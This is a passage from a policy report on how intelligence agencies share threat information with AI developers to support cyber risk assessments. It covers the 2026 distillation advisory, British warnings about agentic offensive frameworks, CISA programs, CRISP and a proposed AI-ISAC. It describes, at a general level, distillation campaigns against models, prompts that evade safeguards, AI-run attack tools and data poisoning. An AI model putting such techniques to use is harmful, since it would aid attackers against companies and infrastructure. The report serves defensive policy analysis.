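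InformationWeek's *NSA's Malware Heroics Questioned By Security Experts* reported that many security professionals were unimpressed. In Errata Security's *How we know the 60 Minutes NSA interview was crap* (2013), the researcher Robert Graham guessed that some real event was behind the story but complained that nobody had given any details. He called the technical explanation "gibberish." Another problem is that computers from different makers use different BIOS software, so one malicious update could hardly destroy them all.

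Another critique, emptywheel's *Did NSA Just Reveal Its China BIOS Story Was Made Up?* (2017), argued that China depended too heavily on the American economy to want to wreck it. It also cited a notice that the NSA had sent Congress two days before the broadcast, listing classified information the agency had authorized for disclosure, apparently to CBS. The readable parts did not mention the plot. This is weak evidence that the plot was made up, because the NSA had blacked out other parts and one readable item referred vaguely to government efforts against cyber threats.

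The manufacturers could examine their own computers, confirm that the flaw was dangerous and fix it without settling whether anyone was plotting to use it. A warning about a flaw in the recipient's own product is therefore unusually easy to act on. An AI company could likewise check a warning that a certain kind of prompt gets around its model's safeguards, but not a claim that a foreign unit needs 50 hours to reach a set of pump controls.

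### The advisory on distillation

Agencies can warn everyone at once by publishing what they know. On September 8, 2026, the NSA, the FBI and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) published such a warning, *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns*. CISA is a civilian agency in the US Department of Homeland Security.

The agencies accused six companies, DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI, of distilling American models. The companies had allegedly extracted billions of tokens, the fragments of text that models process, through millions of requests since at least late 2024. The agencies listed the models they believed each company had copied, and said, for example, that Moonshot AI had taken "significant" data from Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 to train its own Kimi-K3.

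The agencies also described how the Chinese companies shared premium subscriptions among teams of developers and sent requests through a gray market of intermediaries known as "transfer stations." When an American company blocked one route, automated systems switched to another. The agencies advised American companies to watch for new accounts that immediately use their full allowance, to share their findings with one another, and to subtly alter their answers to suspected copiers. According to SecureWorld's *U.S. Agencies Call Out China's Industrial-Scale Distillation of Frontier AI Models* (2026), the agencies matched the techniques to MITRE ATLAS, a public catalog of attacks on AI systems.

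The agencies revealed much less about how they knew this. They wrote that the Chinese government was "likely" aware of the campaigns, but their section on attribution gave no evidence for it. They also said that DeepSeek copied several models between late 2024 and mid-2025 to train its R1 and V3 models, but those they listed include GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, which came out in August and September 2025, months after R1. The agencies may have meant later versions of DeepSeek's models, or they may have made a mistake, but readers can't tell which.

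Much of the knowledge had probably come from the companies. OpenAI, Google and Anthropic had all reported distillation in February 2026 (Uren, 2026, *U.S. Vows to Fight Distillation Attacks*). According to Just Security, Microsoft's researchers had seen people allegedly linked to DeepSeek taking large amounts of data from OpenAI as early as 2024. The agencies could add a view across several companies, since each company sees only its own traffic.

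An evaluator could use the advisory to test a company's defenses by simulating a copying campaign with hundreds of shared accounts and several routes, then measuring how many requests got through before the company noticed. That test would not measure whether the company's model can hack. For a cyber assessment, the most useful item is the link between Fable 5 and Kimi-K3. If copying also transfers hacking skill, attackers may have a cheap substitute for the American model, and evaluators should measure uplift against what that substitute can do. They can test Kimi-K3's hacking skill themselves.

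Agencies also publish advisories about hackers. Two weeks earlier, the FBI, the NSA and the military's Cyber National Mission Force had released the 36-page *China-Linked Hacking Group QTFY Targets Military and Critical Infrastructure* (2026). A report on one group and its targets is a much better starting point for an evaluator's scenario than a report on copying.

### The British statement on AI-assisted attacks

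The National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), the part of GCHQ that advises the public and companies, published *Familiar weaknesses, exploited faster* (2026) on November 24. The NCSC had seen "a marked rise" since September in attacks that used AI. Martin (2026), in *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks*, reports that the attackers were using "agentic offensive frameworks," software that lets an AI model carry out an attack step by step. Security testers had built these tools to find weaknesses in their clients' networks. The attackers ran them on cheap open models or on models they accessed through illegal resellers.

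The NCSC named six frameworks, of which Artex was getting the most attention. It said they worked faster than human attackers, searched exhaustively, learned immediately from failure and cost little to run. None of the weaknesses they exploited was new, and standard security practice would have prevented nearly all of the attacks. The tools were also noisy, so defenders could detect them easily, though the NCSC warned that future ones might be stealthier.

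An evaluator could turn this into a hacking test within days. The test would need a simulated network with well-known weaknesses and ordinary monitoring, one of the named frameworks, a cheap open model and the developer's new model. The evaluator would record how long each model took, what it cost and how many alarms it set off. If the new model got in no faster than the open one but set off far fewer alarms, it would be dangerous in the way the NCSC was worried about.

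The statement would not supply the baseline, however. In Martin's account, the NCSC gave no number of attacks, success rate or cost, and did not say how long the same attackers had taken before they had the tools. Its remark about noise also needs care because the evidence came at least partly from organizations that reported incidents, which would leave out attackers who used AI too quietly for their victims to notice. GCHQ might know about such attackers from its own spying, but the public cannot tell whether the NCSC checked.

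### Late, overclassified and short of context

In 2010 the Government Accountability Office, which audits US agencies for Congress, found similar gaps when it surveyed companies that run critical infrastructure. Of these companies, 98 percent expected the government to give them timely threat information they could act on, but only 27 percent said they were getting it to a great or moderate extent.

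More recent complaints are about missing context. In 2022 the Department of Homeland Security's inspector general reviewed an automated system that CISA uses to exchange technical warning signs with companies under the 2015 information-sharing law. Participants told the auditors that most of these signs came with too little context to help them decide what to do. Evaluators need context even more than defenders, who can at least block a suspicious internet address without knowing who uses it.

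The evidence on overclassification is more mixed. Congress passed a law against it in 2010 and ordered inspectors general to investigate. The Justice Department's inspector general reported in 2013 that officials often misunderstood the rules and had marked some documents wrongly, but did not find widespread misclassification. Correctly classified information can be just as hard to share, so better marking would solve only part of the sharing problem.

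Delay matters more for AI than it did for water pumps or desktop computers. The three big American developers publicly reported distillation in February 2026. ASIS International's *U.S. Government Claims China is Engaged in ‘Industrial-Scale Campaign’* reports that a White House memo in April accused China of running an "industrial-scale" campaign. In the memo, the White House also promised to share information with the companies. The agencies published the detailed advisory in September, seven months after the companies' own reports. They may have told the companies more in private before then. Without a private channel, a developer could have released and replaced a model during the seven months it waited for a baseline.

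### What the listener gives up

CSET thinks agencies can do much better without endangering their sources. The agencies have long experience running facilities at different levels of security, and can pass on what they have learned without mentioning any spy or intercept. CSET also wants information to flow in both directions, since AI companies see attacks that agencies do not. It regards such measures as cheap, with "minimal downside risk."

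That argument is persuasive for protecting companies, because advice on how to guard a building or a server does not depend on a secret source, and the company can judge whether it makes sense. It is less persuasive for cyber assessments, where the useful facts concern foreign hackers and often depend on secret sources. CSET argues that intelligence can help with risk assessment, but its working examples are classified tests for chemical, biological and nuclear risks. Government experts take part directly in those tests, which helps more than a tear-line or a briefing would.

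The NSA's own public account also emphasizes protection. Its AI Security Center, founded in 2023, works with companies and has published advice on deploying AI systems securely. *NSA says it's collaborating with AI labs against foreign threats* (Lotz, 2026) reports that in December 2026, amid a dispute over encryption guidance, the agency said it was helping AI companies defend themselves against foreign spies who target "their models, research, and people." It also denied slowing down the technology. As Lotz reports it, the statement does not mention sharing what the NSA knows about attackers so that companies can improve their tests.

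A briefing gives an agency no formal power over a company. The executives briefed about the BIOS could have done nothing in response. But the agency gains influence by choosing what to tell them, and it can mislead them without saying anything false.

In another invented example, an attack has two stages, and public sources suggest that attackers need 100 hours for each, or 200 in total. Testers using the company's model need 80 hours for both, so the estimated uplift is 200 ÷ 80 = 2.5. The agency knows that attackers need 200 hours for the first stage but only 50 for the second, so the true baseline is 250 hours and the true uplift is 250 ÷ 80, or about 3.1.

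Suppose the agency passes on only the first figure. The company replaces 100 with 200, gets a baseline of 300 hours and calculates an uplift of 300 ÷ 80 = 3.75. Although the agency's figure is accurate, the new estimate is too high by as much as the old one was too low. If the company delays releases at an uplift of 3.5, it would delay this one because of the agency's briefing. If the agency had passed on only the second figure, the company would have calculated 150 ÷ 80, or about 1.9, and underestimated the risk.

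This can happen without the agency intending it. Officials may find one figure easier to declassify than the other, or may think only the alarming one is worth a meeting. The company could protect itself by asking for the figures for both stages before it runs the test, and keeping the public estimates for both if the agency refuses either request. It could also publish its results using both the public estimates and the agency's figures, if the agency allows those figures to be used publicly.

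## CISA's Joint Cyber Defense Collaborative

The Joint Cyber Defense Collaborative is meant to get companies and agencies working together on the same threat, mostly with unclassified information, whereas in a briefing executives listen to officials. CISA runs it, so an AI company that joins deals with a civilian agency that doesn't gather intelligence itself.

CISA launched the Collaborative in August 2021, after Congress told it to set up an office where government and industry could plan together. The SolarWinds espionage campaign, which a private security firm discovered in December 2020, had also shown that companies could see much that agencies could not. The first members included Amazon, Google, Microsoft and several security firms, along with the NSA, the FBI and the military's Cyber Command. Foreign governments now take part too. According to the trade publication Cybersecurity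 Dive, members plan for future threats, analyze ongoing attacks and publish advice for defenders.

### How far a message may travel

Members label what they share under the Traffic Light Protocol, an international convention for sensitive but unclassified information. The label sets how widely recipients may share a message, which largely determines what an AI company's testers could do with it.

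| Label | Who may see the message | What testers could do with it |
|---|---|---|
| TLP:RED | Only the people in the meeting or on the message | Press for more tests without giving the reason |
| TLP:AMBER+STRICT | People in the recipient's organization who need it | Build it into an internal test |
| TLP:AMBER | The same people, and clients who need it | Build it into an internal test and warn customers |
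| TLP:GREEN | The recipient's wider professional community | Share the test with other developers |
| TLP:CLEAR | Anyone | Publish the test |

The protocol relies on trust because its labels have no legal force, though a company that ignores one may stop receiving information. The protocol requires no clearance and has no rule about citizenship. In the earlier example, ten of the twelve people who wrote a company's hacking tests could not see a classified report. All twelve could read a report marked TLP:AMBER+STRICT if their company decided they needed it, whereas a government official makes that decision for a classified report.

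When a report comes in, CISA sorts it, checks it and combines it with what other members have sent. It removes the sender's identity, adds context and decides who else should have the result. The sender's label still applies, so a company can stop its report from reaching its competitors.

### Log4j and the invasion of Ukraine

Two early episodes are the best evidence that the Collaborative is useful. In December 2021, researchers disclosed a flaw in Log4j, a free component that a great many programs use to record events. An attacker could take over a computer by getting it to record a certain line of text. No single company knew every product that contained the component. CISA brought members together within days and published a list of affected products, which software makers and outside researchers helped fill in. The Collaborative's contribution was coordination, which required no secret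 information because the flaw was already public.

Two months later, as Russian troops gathered around Ukraine, CISA and the members worked on a plan for responding to Russian cyberattacks on the United States. CISA also launched Shields Up, a public campaign urging every American organization to tighten its defenses, though it said it knew of no specific, credible threat to the country. The US government had good intelligence about the coming invasion, but the public warning gave companies only a likely attacker and a reason to act quickly. An evaluator could have used it to choose a scenario but would have had to find the techniques elsewhere.

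Neither episode is strong evidence that the Collaborative made a difference. Companies had strong reasons to patch Log4j without it. No major Russian cyberattack on American infrastructure followed the invasion, but nobody can tell whether the preparations helped prevent one.

The Collaborative also has few employees for such ambitious work. Contractors wrote its memos, arranged its meetings and handled much of its contact with more than 100 other agencies. In July 2025 the Department of Homeland Security failed to renew a contract with the technology firm ICF in time, and the Collaborative went from more than 100 ICF contractors to 10, people familiar with the matter told Cybersecurity Dive. A CISA spokeswoman said the agency was taking steps to avoid any effect on operations, but CISA would not say what those steps were.

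### Two exercises and a playbook

CISA first brought AI companies into this work in 2024 with two tabletop exercises, in which participants talk through how they would handle an invented emergency. Microsoft hosted one, and Scale AI, which supplies training data to AI developers, hosted the other. CISA said about 150 AI specialists from government, industry and other countries took part. The companies it quoted when announcing the results were Cisco, HiddenLayer, Palo Alto Networks, Protect AI and Stability AI. Most of them are better known for security products than for training large models.

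The exercise scenario was a multistage attack involving an AI system. CISA's *Joint Cyber Defense Collaborative (JCDC) Artificial Intelligence Cyber Tabletop Exercise Series* describes the organizers' goals as learning how companies would respond, what information they could usefully share with one another and where their plans fell short. In the second exercise, AI companies and infrastructure operators tested draft instructions for sharing information. The goals did not include measuring what a model could do for an attacker.

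The instructions became CISA's *AI Cybersecurity Collaboration Playbook*, published on January 14, 2025. Everything in it is voluntary. Its checklist for reporting an incident or vulnerability has nine groups of questions, ranging from how the victim first noticed the attack to who might be behind it. CISA accepts incomplete answers. Several of the questions would interest someone who designs hacking tests.

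| What CISA asks for | What it could change in a cyber assessment |
|---|---|
| Sector of the victims | The choice of scenario |
| Techniques, matched to a public catalog if possible | The tasks at each stage |
| Defenses that the attacker evaded, and how | The simulated defenses |
| Tools the attacker used | What to assume attackers can already do |
| Harmful prompts and the model's responses | Tests of the model's safeguards |
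| Dates and times of the activity | A rough idea of how long a stage took |

CISA also asks how confident the sender is and whether the information came from a non-public source. An evaluator needs both answers to decide how much weight to give a report.

Only the dates and times come near a baseline, and they are easy to misuse. Suppose a hacker enters a network at 9 a.m. on Monday and reaches the pump controls at 5 p.m. on Wednesday. The records span 56 hours, but the hacker slept, worked on other victims and spent perhaps 12 hours on this one. If testers using a model need 8 hours for the same work, the uplift is 12 ÷ 8 = 1.5. A developer that mistook the 56 hours for working time would calculate 56 ÷ 8 = 7. The victim would not know about the 12 hours, though an agency that had read the hacker's messages might.

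Incident reports also share the bias of Mandiant's and Google's data, since they come only from organizations that noticed something.

The playbook's scope is another obstacle. CISA excludes what it calls AI safety topics, including risks to human life, health and property, and leaves companies to handle them under their own procedures. If a developer's pre-release test showed that its model could shut down a water plant, the developer would have trouble fitting that result into the checklist, because no attack had taken place and the danger was to people's lives. However, CISA does invite AI specialists to propose technical exchanges about emerging threats and adversaries, so an evaluator could ask for one on how a certain group hides from monitoring software.

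### What companies get in return

CISA describes in detail what companies should send but is much vaguer about what they will receive in return. It lists eight things it may do with a report, such as notifying victims, sharing ways to detect an attack and distributing threat intelligence. It sets no deadlines and does not promise any particular response.

The best public figures on the traffic come from a separate CISA service, Automated Indicator Sharing, which began in 2016. Participants' computers exchange indicators, which are technical signs of an attack such as a hostile internet address, along with measures for blocking it. DHS OIG's *CISA Has Not Finalized Plans for Automated Cyber Threat Information Sharing* (2025), an audit by the Homeland Security inspector general's office, contains these counts:

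| Year | Participants | Indicators and defensive measures shared |
|---|---|---|
| 2017 | 188 | 1.7 million |
| 2020 | 304 | 12.0 million |
| 2021 | 150 | 9.9 million |
| 2022 | 135 | 0.8 million |
| 2023 | 88 | 1.1 million |
| 2024 | 105 | 10.3 million |

The recovery in 2024 came mostly from one cybersecurity platform, which joined in March and added more than 4 million items to each of the service's two main collections, one for federal agencies and one for all participants. Without it, the total would have been about 1.5 million. The total had collapsed in 2022 because one federal agency that had been sharing about 9 million items stopped. The inspector general blamed CISA for doing too little to recruit other participants.

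The auditors asked 135 participants for their opinions, and only ten replied, all of them private organizations. Those who gave interviews found the service useful. CISA officials reported that participants had more trouble picking out what applied to their own sector than dealing with the volume. The service costs about $1 million a month to run.

Very little of the shared information seems to be the government's own knowledge. CISA shares some of its findings in a small third collection for companies that sign an extra agreement. That collection received 6,151 items in 2024, down from nearly 14,000 the year before. Federal agencies can also contribute to the collection that everyone sees, but officials told the auditors that agencies remained reluctant. Some preferred to share only with other agencies, and some thought they had nothing unique to offer.

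In 2023, CISA gave 2,315 classified indicators and defensive measures to a small number of infrastructure companies through a program called Enhanced Cybersecurity Services. It closed the program that December and shared no classified indicators in 2024. According to the DHS Office of Inspector General, CISA had concluded that the classified indicators cost more in technology and staff "than any assumed successes warranted."

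That verdict is a warning for anyone who hopes to send agency secrets to AI companies in bulk, but it applies to indicators, which are often useless within days because the attacker can switch to another address. A company must also keep special equipment to use classified indicators. A baseline of 50 hours is a single number that might hold for a year, and using it would require no special equipment once an agency had released it.

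CISA kept granting security clearances to people in the private sector after it stopped sharing classified indicators. It granted 396 in 2024, up from 256 in 2023, and the number of active clearances rose from 1,819 to 1,991. Clearance holders can still attend classified briefings, under the same limits as any cleared employee.

### Legal protection that keeps expiring

A company that reports a cyberattack admits that it was breached. A customer might sue, a regulator might investigate, or a journalist might request the report under freedom of information law. The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 removes much of that risk. It lets companies share threat indicators and defensive measures with the government and with each other, even where other laws would forbid it. Officials may not use the information for regulatory enforcement or release it to the public, and the company keeps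 its trade secret protection and legal privileges. Roll Call's *Cyber information-sharing law stuck in Senate stalemate* (2026) notes that the act also protects companies from antitrust claims, which matters when competitors share information.

Before the Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015, companies had no convenient way to exchange cyber threat information, according to the Government Accountability Office's *Implementation of CISA 2015*. The act required the Director of National Intelligence and several departments to write procedures for sharing classified threat indicators, but it doesn't require any agency to share a particular secret.

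The protection covers information about AI only if it counts as a threat indicator or a defensive measure. A flaw that a model discovers in real software during a test probably counts, because the act's definition includes security vulnerabilities, but the model's score on the test probably does not. A developer that wanted CISA's opinion on whether its tests resemble real attacks might therefore have to share its results without legal protection.

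Michael Daniel, head of the Cyber Threat Alliance, whose member companies exchange threat intelligence, told Roll Call that the existing definitions could cover much of what AI requires. He would still like Congress to add newer problems such as distillation.

The act expired on September 30, 2025, and Congress has since revived it for short periods through funding bills. It has lapsed twice, according to *Congress Has Let the Government's Cyber Info-Sharing Law Lapse Twice* (Bureaucracy Times, 2026). The latest extension runs to December 11, 2026 (DiMolfetta, *Stopgap funding bill temporarily extends key cyber info-sharing law*, 2026).

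Rand Paul, the Republican who chairs the Senate's homeland security committee, has blocked a longer renewal. He wants Congress to restrict officials from pressing social media companies to remove posts, which he accuses CISA of doing under President Biden. Biden's administration denied that the agency had interfered with free speech. *Business groups mount fresh campaign for long-term renewal of information sharing law* (Starks, 2026) reports that the House version of the annual defense bill would renew the act for ten years, but the Senate version would not. Thirty-five business groups asked the negotiators on November 1 to adopt the House's language, arguing that AI has shortened the time between a flaw's discovery and its use in an attack. A change in the committee's leadership could end the deadlock in 2027, but the act is due to expire before then.

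The uncertainty seems to have done limited damage so far. Daniel had not seen much change among companies that already shared information, though he thought the uncertainty might have discouraged others from starting. Those others include AI developers that have not yet joined such exchanges.

### From CIPAC to ANCHOR-CI

In March 2025, the Trump administration removed another protection by abolishing the Critical Infrastructure Partnership Advisory Council (CIPAC). Since 2006, CIPAC had let officials and infrastructure companies meet in private, exempt from the usual open-meeting rules. Representatives of several industries told reporters that, after CIPAC closed, their industries stopped discussing some sensitive subjects with the government.

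The Department of Homeland Security announced a replacement in the summer of 2026, the Alliance of National Councils for Homeland Operational Resilience – Critical Infrastructure, or ANCHOR-CI. Its meetings are also exempt from the open-meeting law. Intelligence officials may take part, according to the department's notice, quoted in CyberScoop's *DHS to unveil replacement council for critical infrastructure cybersecurity*. CISA manages councils for single sectors, for problems that cross sectors, for industries that span several sectors, and for regions. AI developers might fit the third kind. They could then ask intelligence officials about attackers privately, at meetings run by a civilian agency.

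ANCHOR-CI, however, lacks CIPAC's liability protections. Errol Weiss, chief security officer of the health sector's information sharing center, told Smart Cities Dive that industry leaders had counted on those protections to speak candidly about vulnerabilities. The 2015 act would not fully replace them, since a conversation about a company's weak points can go well beyond threat indicators.

CISA also has more control over who attends. The HIPAA Journal's *ANCHOR-CI Framework Strengthens Partnerships and Information Sharing to Secure Critical Infrastructure* notes that private councils chose their own representatives under CIPAC. CISA now approves proposed members and can appoint others. After the government's treatment of Anthropic, an AI company might reasonably wonder whether it could lose a seat over a dispute with another department.

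### A smaller agency

CISA has lost roughly a third of its workforce since the start of Trump's second term, Bhakta (2026) reported in *One Year After DOGE Cuts, Cybersecurity Agency Struggles Over Staffing*. A former senior official said the agency was "undoubtedly doing less," according to Axios' *How Trump 2.0 has shaped and shrunk the top U.S. cyber agency* (2026). Madhu Gottumukkala, then acting director, responded to such criticism by telling Congress that in 2025 CISA had helped more than 4,000 victims of cyber incidents, assessed more than 30,000 incidents, and issued 39 advisories jointly with other agencies.

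Those numbers are large, but they cover emergency work and published warnings. To help with a cyber assessment, CISA would need people who understand both hacking and AI models and have time to work with a developer before a release. It does not seem to be planning for that. Its new strategic plan mentions AI only briefly (Geller, 2026, *CISA promises proactive critical infrastructure defense in new strategic plan*), and the agency was missing from public discussion of the White House's AI task force (Geller, 2026, *As the White House touts its AI task force*).

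CISA's limited power has one advantage for developers. Neither the playbook nor the 2015 act lets the agency set a threshold for a model or delay a release, and a company can stop sending reports at any time. Of the arrangements described so far, this one gives the government the least oversight authority.

But CISA has little authority over the agencies that hold the secrets. It did not originally classify the indicators it shared in 2023, so it had to keep the markings other agencies had put on them. If an evaluator asked CISA for the 50-hour baseline, CISA would have to ask the agency that had watched the attackers, and that agency could refuse.

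## Information sharing centers and the proposed centers for AI

Companies also run their own exchanges, called information sharing and analysis centers (ISACs), through which members in the same industry warn one another about attacks. The banking, hospital and water industries each have one. Ball (2025), who runs the electricity industry's center, the E-ISAC, described it to a House subcommittee in *Testimony of Michael Ball*. The E-ISAC opened in 1999 and serves more than 1,900 member and partner organizations.

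A member that notices something odd, such as a burst of failed logins, can report it by email, phone, secure website or automatic feed. Analysts compare the report with others, add context and send a warning under a Traffic Light Protocol label. According to the E-ISAC's *Information Sharing Guide* (2026), they first remove anything that identifies the member, unless the member agrees to be named. If three utilities report the same hostile address, the other members learn that three utilities saw it, but not their names.

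Many centers are funded by members' dues. Electricity customers ultimately pay for the E-ISAC, which costs $38 million according to a critic in Energy Central's *NERC's role in public-private security collaboration can deter utilities from sharing information*. The critic mainly objects that the center belongs to the North American Electric Reliability Corporation (NERC), which writes and enforces security rules for the grid, so a utility that reports a break-in is telling a division of its own regulator. NERC keeps the center separate from its enforcement staff, and the center does no compliance reviews. Even so, a report by CSC 2.0, a project that continues the work of a congressional commission on cybersecurity, found that NERC's role can deter utilities from sharing, though others call that concern overblown.

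An evaluator could learn from an ISAC which techniques attackers are using against an industry. But members can report only what they notice, so their reports omit undetected attacks, as do the ones CISA collects.

### How utilities use secrets they never see

The Cybersecurity Risk Information Sharing Program (CRISP) looks for what utilities have missed. The Department of Energy developed the technology, and the E-ISAC manages the program. It has five steps:

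1. A utility pays a fee and installs a device that collects data about traffic on its business network.
2. The device sends the data to a national laboratory with cleared staff.
3. Analysts compare the data with classified intelligence. The Department of Energy is part of the US intelligence community, so it can obtain reports that an industry body could not.
4. The utility receives an alert that it can act on without a clearance. The program can also pass classified details to people who have one.
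5. The E-ISAC shares the findings on its secure website, where members outside the program can use them.

Suppose the NSA knows from an intercepted message that a foreign hacking unit has rented a certain server. The laboratory searches the data from 100 utilities and finds that a computer at one of them contacted the server on nine nights. It tells that utility to examine the computer, without mentioning the intercept. If the NSA had instead given the server's address to all 100 utilities, one careless employee could have alerted the hackers.

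The participating utilities serve more than 90 percent of US electricity customers, by Ball's count, up from the 75 percent given in the Department of Energy's *Energy Sector Cybersecurity Preparedness*. These percentages overstate the program's completeness, because large utilities serve most customers and many small ones may still be outside. Cost has been a barrier for small utilities, and E&E News' *DOE seeks to offer cyberthreat-sharing defenses to small utilities* describes early plans for a cheaper version, known unofficially as CRISP Light. Since 2018 the department has helped smaller utilities, mostly cooperatives and municipal companies, to take part, at a cost of about $3 million a year. Some of them supply remote military sites, so a foreign state may care about them more than their size suggests.

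The best evidence that CRISP works is its early reporting on Volt Typhoon, a Chinese state group that breaks into American infrastructure to prepare for later disruption. CRISP began reporting on the group in October 2022, seven months before Microsoft and CISA told the public. The group worked through hijacked home and office routers and used its victims' own software tools, so a utility would have seen little that looked hostile. An analyst who already knew which routers the group had hijacked would have had a much better chance of detecting the intrusion.

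The seven-month head start was useful, but Volt Typhoon had been active since mid-2021, more than a year before CRISP reported it. Ball did not say how many utilities found intruders because of the early reports. He was also asking Congress to fund the program for small utilities, so his account is not a neutral evaluation.

The program has two other weaknesses. It monitors business networks, while the equipment that runs a power grid is usually on separate ones. In the earlier example, hackers needed 50 hours to get from an office network to a set of pump controls. A program like this might detect them on the office network but miss them reaching the controls. Some utilities also disliked the idea. E&E News' *Grid’s ‘town crier’ separates cyber signal from noise* calls it one of the few cases of a government-linked program actively scanning private American networks.

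### What an AI developer could send

CISA's discontinued service sent classified indicators to companies. CRISP instead brings companies' data to the laboratory that holds the classified report. The report stays there, so officials have to consider only what the alert reveals.

An AI developer could use the same arrangement for cyber assessments. It has at least three kinds of data worth sending.

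| What the developer sends | What cleared analysts compare it with | What might come back |
|---|---|---|
| Usage patterns: when, how and from where suspicious accounts use a model | The networks and habits of known hacking units | "These 40 accounts probably belong to one state group" |
| Test transcripts: every command a model gave in a simulated attack, and the response | How real attackers work, and what real defenders miss | "Do not assume that the alarm at step 12 would stop a real attack" |
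| Model outputs: for example, malicious code written during a test | Secret collections of attackers' tools | "Several groups already have something as good" |

Usage patterns would help a developer choose which attacker to model in a scenario. A developer can already see that someone is using its model to write phishing emails in Polish. If it learned that the user was a military unit that normally attacks railways, it could build a scenario around that unit. Model outputs would help the developer assess uplift, because code that several groups already have saves them little work.

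Test transcripts are the most useful of the three. An example is the case of the cleared engineer who knew that hackers can hide from a brand of monitoring software but could not tell her colleagues. If the company sent its test transcripts to a laboratory, an analyst there could mark the point where the software raised the alarm and advise the company to let the attack continue. The company could then rerun the test from that point. It would learn part of the secret, that the alarm is unreliable, but not how hackers defeat it. The analyst could hide even the alarm's unreliability by marking several alarms, but this would make the test less accurate.

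The developer would share more sensitive information than a utility does. Its usage patterns reveal information about its customers, while its transcripts show what an unreleased model can do and may contain a working attack on an unpatched flaw. A utility's traffic records are of little use to a spy agency except for finding spies, but an agency that received a new way into a common operating system might prefer to keep it secret and use it.

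Secrets can also leak through the laboratory's answers, even if it answers only yes or no. Suppose a developer knows that attackers need between 1 and 128 hours for a stage of an attack. The developer asks whether they need more than 64 hours, then keeps halving the range. Three answers narrow it to 16 hours, and seven give the exact number. The laboratory would have to limit the number of questions.

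The laboratory could reveal less by telling the developer only whether the model's uplift reaches the threshold for adding safeguards. In the earlier example, testers using the model needed 40 hours, and the threshold was an uplift of 2. The developer could send both numbers. The laboratory, knowing that real attackers need 50 hours without AI, would reply that the uplift is below 2. The developer could then work out only that attackers need less than 80 hours without AI.

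But then the laboratory has made the decision. A utility that gets an alert can search its computers for hackers, but a developer that hears only "below 2" has nothing to examine, so nobody at the company will be able to tell if the laboratory is wrong. A marked-up transcript is easier to check because an experienced tester can judge whether each comment makes sense.

### The AI-ISAC

In July 2025, the Trump administration's AI Action Plan called for an information sharing and analysis center (ISAC) for AI. The Department of Homeland Security was to lead the work, in collaboration with the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) and the Office of the National Cyber Director. According to Cybersecurity Dive, the center is meant to share intelligence about AI security threats across the country's "critical infrastructure sectors." It would be the first ISAC to cover a technology rather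 than an industry.

In February 2026, Nick Andersen, a senior CISA official, told reporters that a "pre-decisional memo" with several options was circulating in the government, according to Nextgov's *AI info-sharing center is in development, CISA official says*. He knew of no launch date. He wanted to avoid duplicating what companies already had, and to get the center right so that the industry would not later form "a separate, parallel group". The government does not appear to have launched the center by early December 2026, more than 16 months after the plan.

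Other bodies have meanwhile taken over some of its likely work. In July the White House (2026) announced Gold Eagle, a software vulnerability clearinghouse that Trump had ordered in June. AI developers and companies that provide essential services use it to share flaws that advanced models have found, so that they don't all search the same software. Claims Journal's *US Launching AI and Cybersecurity Coordination Group, White House Says* (2026) reports that Trump had assigned the Treasury, the Pentagon, the NSA and the national cyber director's office to set it up. Gold Eagle's records could be valuable to an evaluator because they would show what models find in real software, and OpenAI's "critical" threshold depends partly on that. But the clearinghouse exists to get flaws repaired, and the White House did not offer the records for testing models.

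Geller (2026) reported in *White House AI task force faces expertise, partnership challenges* that in October Trump announced a "Super Intelligence Force" to coordinate the government's dealings with AI firms, infrastructure companies and civil society groups. CISA has been missing from the task force, and experts told Geller that its absence could make it harder to work with infrastructure companies. CISA's parent department, which was supposed to lead the AI-ISAC, thus seems to be losing influence over AI.

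IT-ISAC, the technology industry's information sharing center, opposes creating a new center for AI. Its paper *Leverage Existing ISACs to Share AI Threat Information* argues that AI is only one of the tools attackers use, and that nobody has set up an ISAC for others such as phishing or custom malware. Existing centers already discuss AI threats, each knows its own industry, and they exchange information through a national council. If agencies have intelligence about AI threats, nothing prevents them from sharing it with these centers now.

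That last argument is hard to answer, because federal agencies have been reluctant to contribute even to CISA's automated exchange, and a new center would not make them more willing to share. The comparison with phishing is weaker, because phishing has no equivalent of the handful of companies that make the most capable AI models, test them before release and can change them. Advice to those companies can change the tools attackers have next year. The IT-ISAC also has an interest here, since a new center might compete with it for members.

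Banerjee and Aarne (2026), in *AI Integrity*, make the opposite complaint. They want an AI-ISAC, but they read the Action Plan as describing one for infrastructure companies that use AI, when the companies that build the most advanced models need it more. The plan's wording supports this reading, since "critical infrastructure sectors" does not clearly include AI developers. But Andersen spoke of supporting the AI industry, which suggests that developers would be included. The memo may have settled the question, but it is not public.

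Membership matters a good deal for cyber assessments, because a center for developers could tell the people who test models which attackers to imitate, whereas a center for AI users would tell a hospital how to protect its chatbot. Banerjee and Aarne would include five developers (OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI), four operators of large data centers, and four government bodies (the NSA, the FBI, CISA and the Office of the Director of National Intelligence). Agencies would send profiles of attackers, warnings of operations in progress, and intelligence on unpublished flaws in the systems used to build AI. Companies would send reports of incidents and new methods of attack.

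The proposed centers for AI are meant to keep foreign states from tampering with models, for example by poisoning the training data, so most of the information they shared would help developers protect their own systems. The profiles of threat groups could also help evaluators. A profile that described a group's skills, patience and usual targets would be a good basis for a test scenario, provided the agencies released it in a form the test designers could read.

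A center with so few developers would also struggle to keep reports anonymous. If one of the E-ISAC's 1,900 organizations reports a theft, other members can hardly guess which. If one of five AI developers does, each of the others has at least a one in four chance of guessing right, and probably a much better one. Competition law is another concern, because existing protections may not cover information about attacks such as data poisoning, as Banerjee and Aarne point out. They want the Department of Homeland Security to declare this information safe to share, but the department probably could not do so alone, because the Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission enforce the antitrust laws. CNAS (2026), a Washington think tank, notes that the administration's plans rely on the voluntary sharing that the 2015 information-sharing law protects. That protection may soon lapse again.

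Developers already share some information through the Frontier Model Forum, without the government. Congress or the administration could also settle whether developers count as critical infrastructure. *The push to designate AI as the next critical infrastructure sector* (Johnson, 2026) describes a report that calls for making AI a critical infrastructure sector with CISA as its lead agency. The designation would remove the doubt about whether AI companies qualify for the clearances and classified sharing that the government reserves for critical infrastructure, but an agency would still have to decide to share something.

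### Hersman's AI Threat Fusion Center

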